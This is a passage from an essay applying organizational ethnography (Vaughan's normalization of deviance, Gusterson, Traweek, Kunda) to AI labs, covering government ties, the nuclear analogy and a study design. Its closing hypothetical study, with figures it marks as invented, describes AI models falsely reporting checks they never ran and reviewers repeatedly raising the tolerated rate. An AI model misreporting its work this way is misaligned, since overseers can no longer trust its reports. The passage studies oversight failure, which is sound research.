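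Vaughan's five steps need an addition when researchers apply them to AI labs. A recovered booster provided evidence once per flight, whereas an AI model keeps producing it for as long as people use the model. This evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret, because most users don't report anything, some complaints have nothing to do with the model, and a serious case can look like hundreds of harmless ones. A researcher would need to know which complaints can lead a lab to reopen a release decision, and who has the authority to reopen it.

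Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Fortune listed several wrongful-death suits in June 2026. A user who was already in trouble might have come to harm even without the chatbot. Still, the suits could give researchers records that Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did not, because the families' lawyers have reason to ask what staff knew about a model's behavior and when.

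Having so many customers also changes what a company's statements are for. Sun says that in their early years the labs spoke mainly to investors and to the researchers they hoped to hire, many of whom cared about safety. Their warnings about AI were on video and eventually reached the public, so executives who now promise that AI will be a helpful tool sound to many people as if they have changed their story. Tech could tell engineers one thing and customers another more easily than an AI lab can, so a researcher who analyzes a lab's speeches as Kunda did has to ask which audience each one was written for.

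Sun partly sympathizes with the public's anger. She points out that when American factories brought in machines in the twentieth century, most had unions that could bargain over safety and wages, but most office workers today have none. People who dislike the gamble now protest against data centers and boo at graduations. Laura Nader's democratic argument for studying up is stronger when a billion people use the product.

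### The government as customer and opponent

Three of the four classic settings depended on the American government, which owned Livermore's work, ran NASA and paid for SLAC. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed after the war to pay for giant machines like the Stanford accelerator because no university could afford them. AI labs instead raise their money from investors and customers, and the government has sought them out.

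This reversal is easy to see at Los Alamos. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of one of its models. The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer also used to simulate nuclear weapons. That August, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models (NNSA 2025). Scientists at Livermore and Sandia can use it too. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by how fast people became dependent on it. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role".

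The successors of the weapons designers Gusterson studied are now an AI lab's customers. A fieldworker could study them as both designers and customers, and ask whether older designers worry more about novices trusting a code now that it can generate a confident-sounding explanation of its answer in English.

Private companies can also refuse the government, up to a point. Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, discuss Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was partly over the company's limits on using its models in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court, though by July officials had backed away from some of their positions. Keating quotes Jack Shanahan, a former Air Force general, as saying that a traditional defense contractor, by contrast, would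 respond to a Pentagon request for a Death Star only by asking how big it should be.

Thiokol dropped its recommendation against launching when its main customer objected, whereas Anthropic kept its limits in its dispute with the Pentagon and accepted the consequences. But a chief executive can defend a published principle more easily than an engineer can defend a doubt about cold rubber that he can't quantify. Anthropic's firmness is therefore poor evidence of how its managers treat an ambiguous test result. Sun sees the dispute as a sign that the personal beliefs of a few people can decide how AI is used, and gives Amodei's refusal to sell to Chinese companies as another example.

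The government can also get what it wants by restricting a lab's products. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later called the emerging arrangement a licensing system in practice. At Livermore, nobody's livelihood depended on whether a federal department would let the public have a product. People preparing a release at an AI lab must now consider officials as well as customers, and a fieldworker would need to find out who speaks to those officials and what they promise.

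The labs have dealt with the government in different ways. OpenAI supplied the weapons laboratories around the time its leaders were presenting AI as a benefit to all of humanity. Some Google employees objected years ago to Project Maven, a military program that used AI to help find targets. Gusterson's question about how people come to see weapons work as right applies directly to an engineer who joined OpenAI to build a chatbot and now has colleagues serving Los Alamos. It applies less well to Anthropic's staff, who may take the company's stand against the Pentagon as proof that they work for the right side. That belief could be justified and still make them slower to criticize the company on other subjects.

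### Work that people hand to models

The four researchers could assume that people did the work being studied. At the leading AI labs, models now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. An ethnographer sitting beside an engineer may see them type a few sentences, leave, and come back later to read the results.

The change was visible by August 2025, when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. They reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, and some said they now asked Claude things they would once have asked a colleague. The source is not ideal, because Anthropic was studying its own staff's use of its own product, and the models have improved a great deal since. But the remark about colleagues matters to a fieldworker because Kunda and Traweek listened to the questions colleagues asked each other.

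Traweek's account of how newcomers learn may be the hardest to apply to AI labs, because it depends on juniors doing long, careful jobs for their seniors. Vox reports that AI at Los Alamos can increasingly do work that postdocs and junior researchers used to do. Earl Lawrence, the chief scientist of the lab's AI office, said, "We need to be intentional about how we train the next generation." A newcomer at an AI lab may never write the tedious programs that taught older colleagues where things go wrong. An ethnographer would then have to find out what has replaced that work as a test of who is good.

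Kunda took long hours as a sign of how strongly the culture affected people. Long hours mean something different if an engineer can leave twenty automated agents running overnight and sleep, or can't sleep because one of them might get stuck. The "deletions" that Forsythe found in engineers' accounts of their work may also take a new form. An engineer today might say "I built this in a week" without mentioning the model, or say that Claude built it without mentioning the three days spent checking it.

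Vaughan's method gains the most from this change. When a person fixes a bug by hand, the reasons often go unrecorded, but a model working as an agent leaves a log of its instructions, the commands it ran and usually some written reasoning. A lab that kept these logs would have a far more detailed record of routine work than NASA had. The written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the result, so it needs the same caution as an interview. The logs would also omit conversations between staff, such as one in which two people decided that nobody needed to read the logs.

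The term "normative control" should probably apply only to people, because Kunda's concept is about employees who have lives and opinions of their own and can embrace a role or mock it. Labs also train models to act according to written values, and one could call this the purest form of what Tech's managers wanted. Extending the term to cover training, though, would make it harder to ask the more useful question of whether staff treat the model's work as a colleague's, a tool's or their own when something goes wrong.

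### What is not new

Some habits of AI labs, including rivalry, are quite old, although the labs like to describe themselves as unprecedented. Livermore competed with Los Alamos over weapons designs, and Traweek's physicists feared that another group would finish first. Both sides in the Cold War knew the argument that somebody else will build the dangerous technology anyway. Leaving to start a competitor is also an old Silicon Valley custom, which *Researchers United?* traces to 1957, when eight employees of Shockley Semiconductor left to found Fairchild.

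Technical projects have also absorbed a startling share of a country's resources before. Niels Bohr doubted that the United States could build an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and when he visited Los Alamos he thought it had done so. The data centers that AI companies are building reminded Keating of this. The main difference is that private companies, rather than the government, are paying for them.

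Schedule pressure also looks familiar, though much of it now comes from financial commitments rather than from Congress. Anthropic has contractual commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions. When everyone knows the payment dates, reviewers can feel pressure to hurry without being ordered to. Vaughan's "culture of production" may need less adjustment than any other part of her account.

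Elite recruitment is just as old. AI researchers who receive offers worth millions have even more reason than SLAC's physicists to believe that the best people rise. The belief may be partly true, since few people can do the work, but it gave the physicists a reason to ignore outsiders who did not know the physics. AI researchers will probably likewise tell a sociologist who asks about release decisions that she doesn't understand the models.

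## Carrying a finding from one organization to another

Diane Vaughan knew nothing about engineering when she began studying the Challenger disaster. Her earlier research was on a drugstore chain that cheated a welfare department and on couples who were breaking up. She thought this work would help her understand NASA because she used analogical theorizing, her method of comparing unlike organizations. Anyone who applies a finding from NASA or Livermore to an AI lab is making a similar comparison, usually without following her rules.

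### From a drugstore to a marriage to NASA

Vaughan (2008) describes the method as comparing similar events in social settings "that vary in size, complexity, and function". Her teachers had taught her to compare hospitals with hospitals and families with families, but two hospitals share so many features that it is hard to tell which feature produced an outcome.

Vaughan noticed that she was already working this way in 1981, while turning her dissertation on Revco into a book. Revco was a chain that had used computerized double billing to take more than half a million dollars from Ohio's welfare department. In *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization*, she recalls writing the phrase "legitimate means" and realizing that it came from the sociologist Robert Merton, who had tried to explain crime by individuals. Merton argued that American society teaches everyone to want economic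 success but gives many people no lawful way to achieve it, so some of them break the law.

Vaughan applied Merton's theory to companies instead of people. Companies also compete for scarce things, such as customers and sales territory, and some cheat to get them. The new case also corrected a weakness in the theory, which was mainly about the working class, by showing that successful companies feel pressure to cheat too, because they have to compete to stay at the top.

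Vaughan later turned this experience into working rules. A researcher picks a case because it seems to resemble another one, and treats the resemblance as a hypothesis. The researcher first explains the new case on its own, in enough detail to reveal whatever doesn't fit, and only then compares it with the old one. Some researchers who work this way replace a case that contradicts their theory, but Vaughan keeps it and uses the misfit to improve the theory.

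Her comparison of NASA with failing relationships is the most surprising example. She had collected accounts of separation from married and unmarried couples, gay and straight. One partner, whom she calls the initiator, usually began leaving socially and psychologically long before the other realized that anything was seriously wrong. Vaughan found that even in an organization of two people, the other partner could miss the initiator's unhappiness because the signs came one at a time, among many signs that all was well. The early signs were weak, and the later ones could seem like the trouble every couple has. At NASA, the signs of O-ring damage had been mixed, weak and finally routine in much the same way.

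This part of the explanation held for both, but other parts did not. Unlike a rubber ring, an initiator may soften or hide the message. NASA also had layers of review that no couple has. Its engineers made formal decisions that became precedents, so Vaughan added an organization's own history to her list of causes. She concluded that NASA's managers had made a mistake, whereas Revco's had committed fraud, and she widened her theory from misconduct to all the ways organizations go wrong.

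### Galison's objection

Peter Galison refuses to call his chapters on physics laboratories case studies, and he doubts that they yield general precepts. As Understanding Society explains, his reason is that what physicists mean by an experiment has changed greatly over two centuries, perhaps most of all in the last fifty years. When thousands of people build and run a detector at CERN, it isn't clear who the experimenter is. A precept based on one person's benchtop experiment may not apply there. The meanings of "evaluation" and "release" could change just as much in AI labs, and faster.

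But Galison borrows ideas from distant places too. To explain how theorists, experimenters and engineers work together when they use the same words differently, he uses the idea of a pidgin, a simplified language that groups develop when they need to deal with each other and share no common tongue. So his objection to general laws still leaves researchers free to carry a concept from one place to another and see whether it helps. An ethnographer could look for a pidgin in an AI lab, perhaps in how safety researchers and product managers talk to each other about risk.

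Vaughan hopes for more than that, a general theory, and she cites some evidence that one is possible. Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem took five principles from research on revolutions and checked them against thirteen prison riots. The principles were useful there, even though a prison is not much like a country. This was a real test, because the riots could have followed some other pattern.

Galison's doubt applies more strongly to Vaughan's broadest claims. In 2004 she suggested that the normalization of deviance might explain how child welfare agencies come to overlook abuse in foster families, and even how Victorian reserve about sex gave way to uncensored media. She wrote that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change". If so, finding it in an AI lab would tell us almost nothing about the lab. In the narrower version, people measure a fault, review it, accept it and then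 treat it as a precedent. That version is more useful because a lab might turn out not to work that way.

### When the template supplies the answer

A researcher with a good template may find what it describes even when it isn't there. Vaughan nearly made this mistake with the Challenger launch, which she first took for misconduct. She dropped that explanation in the thirteenth month, after she checked the three most controversial "violations" against NASA's own procedures and found that the rules allowed them. She could rule it out because she had decided that misconduct required broken rules. A researcher who looks only for resemblances to NASA has no similar way to find out that they are wrong.

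After the Columbia accident, Vaughan's theory became a template for the investigators. She warns that sociologists who advise on policy risk "constructing false analogies". The investigators' best safeguard was to study other technical problems from the same years for which NASA had halted launches and made repairs. Vaughan also admits that she stopped thinking critically about the board's work, and her own part in it, once she belonged to the group.

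Two of the four classic books are also about organizations in or near a crisis. Vaughan chose NASA because of an accident, and Livermore had to stop nuclear testing within a few years of Gusterson's arrival. A researcher who learned from these books may see every odd test result at an AI lab as the start of a disaster. Crises also distort the evidence that survives. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before Challenger's launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching, so anyone watching the hearings could easily have thought the engineers all agreed.

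Vaughan's later work helps correct this bias. She did fieldwork at four air traffic control facilities for *Dead Reckoning* (2021), which the biographical note in Vaughan (2024) describes as her "negative case", about a system that mostly gets things right. Comparing an AI lab with both NASA and air traffic control makes it harder to assume the outcome in advance.

### The bomb as a story AI workers already know

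Anyone who uses *Nuclear Rites* to study an AI lab will find that people there already make their own nuclear comparisons. Their main source is probably Richard Rhodes's 900-page 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* reports that the book has become essential reading for Anthropic's employees, whose book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak in late 2025. Dario Amodei has said he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. The book order doesn't show how many employees finished the book, and staff at other labs may care less about it.

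Still, if an engineer at Anthropic says that working there feels like Los Alamos, a researcher can't count this as independent evidence that the two places are alike, because both the engineer and the researcher may have got the idea from Rhodes's book. The comparison is better evidence of how the engineer wants to see the work. Szilard is a flattering person to identify with, since he saw the danger before almost anyone else. A fieldworker could ask whether anybody identifies with Joseph Rotblat, who left the bomb project in 1944 when it became clear that Germany was not going to build a bomb.

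Rhodes doubts that the present is so exceptional. He told The Information that the excitement over AI gives him déjà vu, because people always fear that a new technology will destroy the world. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal "the devil's excrement". He thinks society slowly develops laws and customs around each invention until people can live with it. This is also an argument from analogy, and a looser one than the comparison with the bomb.

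Tallarita (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why would anyone build it?*. He searched Rhodes's book for the reasons that Szilard, Edward Teller, Niels Bohr and others kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to the reasons AI developers give today. He concludes that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is feasible. The similarity may be weaker evidence than it seems, because some developers have read the same book and could be repeating its arguments.

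Critics have raised several objections to the nuclear analogy. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, a blog post written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, points out that the bomb was a clear goal, whereas nobody can say exactly what AI development is aiming at. Inspectors can also detect radiation from bomb materials, while training a powerful model looks much like other heavy computing. Many people on the Manhattan Project believed they would die if they failed, but AI researchers are continuing even though success itself may hurt them.

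CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to a 2023 statement by AI leaders that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It warns that this comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous, and suggests nuclear winter as a better one because the damage would spread in uncertain ways through connected systems. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

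The historian Adam Tooze makes a subtler complaint in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He says that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and usually find a story that ends well. Everyone knows that governments managed the nuclear arms race and that the West won the Cold War, so even a frightening comparison is partly reassuring. This may be part of the appeal of Rhodes's book at a company whose staff worry about catastrophe, and a fieldworker could ask them about it.

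Most of these objections concern the Manhattan Project or nuclear war, and what governments should do. They apply much less to Gusterson's study, which is about a large peacetime workplace. AI's lack of a radioactive signature matters a great deal to a treaty inspector, but it doesn't affect whether secrecy cuts engineers off from their friends. Researchers can also take narrower questions from nuclear history. Matias suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work in AI debates as "stability" did in the Cold War, as words that insiders define to suit themselves. An ethnographer could check this by recording who calls a model "safe" in a meeting and what they say when asked what they mean.

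### A hypothetical year inside one AI lab

The study described from here on is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It assumes an AI lab gives one researcher twelve months of access to its meetings and records, along with a written right to publish. This is a large assumption. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* reported that eight of the ten floors Anthropic occupied were closed to outsiders, and that someone escorted the writer to the bathroom.

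The researcher writes down in advance what each classic study would lead her to expect, and what would prove it wrong.

| Mechanism | Observation sought | Source | Finding that would count against it | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative control (Kunda) | After the lab changes a policy, staff adopt its leaders' reasons and wording | Interviews before and after the change; internal messages | Staff gave the same reasons before the leaders did, or keep disagreeing openly without losing standing | A hospice, where staff believe in the work but own no shares |
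| Testing as a ritual (Gusterson) | Running an evaluation makes people more confident about dangers it did not measure | Short interviews before and after, with testers and with colleagues who only read the results | Confidence changes only on the question tested, and equally in both groups | A drug trial, where an outside regulator judges the results |
| Reputation and machine time (Traweek) | Requests for chips succeed sooner when a well-known person supports them | The log of requests; meetings that decide them | Similar requests wait equally long, whoever supports them | A telescope whose committee does not see applicants' names |
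| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Reviewers accept a fault because they accepted it last time | Fault reports, release reviews, interviews | New evidence supports each acceptance, or reviewers accept unfamiliar faults just as easily | Air traffic control |

Each comparison case lacks something that might explain the result at the lab. For instance, if hospice nurses who own no shares in their employer adopt their managers' wording as readily as AI engineers do, the engineers' shares are probably not the reason.

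### One fault through four releases

To follow the last mechanism, the researcher starts in January and spends two months mostly learning the language. Vaughan found that "acceptable risk" was a standard label on NASA's charts for many shuttle parts, applied after a required analysis. The phrase seemed shocking because the commission had looked only at the booster charts. The hypothetical lab calls some faults "known issues", and the researcher has to find out whether engineers write this after an investigation or instead of one.

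Over the year she attends 41 of the 48 weekly meetings where staff sort the faults found in testing. The lab releases four models, and she sits in on three of the release reviews. The lab's lawyers keep her out of the August review but give her the minutes. She collects 212 fault reports, four release memos and 84 other documents, and does 40 interviews with 26 people. She waits until autumn to interview the most senior people. Vaughan waited until 1992, six years into her research, to interview five key NASA managers, because by then she could ask questions that the commission had not.

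During long programming tasks, every model sometimes reports running a check that it never ran. Testers measure how often this happens using the same 2,000 tasks each time, and in January the team set a limit of 1 percent.

| Release | Tasks with a false report | Limit | Reason for accepting it | Time spent discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.7% | 1% | Under the limit | 25 minutes |
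| May | 1.4% | 1%, raised to 2% at the review | A new filter caught nine in ten false reports before users saw them | 40 minutes |
| August | 1.9% | 2% | Under the limit | 10 minutes |
| November | 2.6% | 2% | "Similar to August" | 4 minutes |

This looks much like the O-ring case, but the lab may have a good defense. If the filter still catches nine in ten false reports in November, users see false reports in about 0.26 percent of tasks, which is less than in February, when there was no filter. If it catches only half of the newer model's false reports, users see them in 1.3 percent of tasks. The researcher therefore most needs to find out whether anyone tested the filter again. If an engineer retested it in October and it worked, that counts against normalization, however careless the November memo sounds. If nobody retested it because the August decision seemed to have settled the matter,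 the researcher has found the step that Vaughan describes.

After the November review, she also asks each of the twelve people who were there, separately, what the first limit was. If nine of them say 2 percent, most of the group has forgotten the original limit.

Vaughan studied past decisions, but the researcher can't ask about the filter during the meeting without changing what happens next. If she watches a risky decision in progress, she may have a duty to speak up, so she and the lab should agree beforehand on which dangers she will report immediately, even if doing so ruins her example.

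One fault proves little, so she goes through the rest. The 212 reports describe 80 different faults, 30 of which appeared in more than one model. The lab fixed 13 of these 30 or delayed a release because of them, and accepted the other 17. For 11 of the 17, somebody brought new evidence each time. For the remaining six, or one in five of the 30, the reviewers relied on having accepted the fault before.

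Whether this is normalization depends on the 50 faults that appeared only once. If reviewers accepted ten of them on equally thin evidence, the rate is also one in five, and haste would explain the record as well as precedent does. If they accepted only one, precedent probably matters. The two groups differ somewhat, since a fault may recur because people judged it too mild to fix. To account for this, she could ask two outside engineers to rate how serious each fault was, without telling them what the lab decided.

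She writes her account without the word "normalization" and shows it to the people in it before comparing any of this with NASA. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, nearly all their corrections were small and factual. The exception came from Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, who told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." An engineer at the lab who had asked for a new test of the filter and got no answer could fairly say the same of an account that left him out.

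The last comparison is with air traffic controllers, who have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart and can't change that distance themselves. At the hypothetical lab, customers' contracts set the limits for four of the 30 recurring faults, and none of those limits moved during the year. The lab's own teams set the limits for the other 26 and raised nine of them. This would suggest that a group drifts more easily when it can move its own limit, as the booster engineers could, which would be a change to Vaughan's theory. But four is a small number, and the customers may have asked only for what the lab could easily deliver. She would therefore look for a week when the lab nearly missed a contract limit, and find out whether people worked on the model or called the customer.
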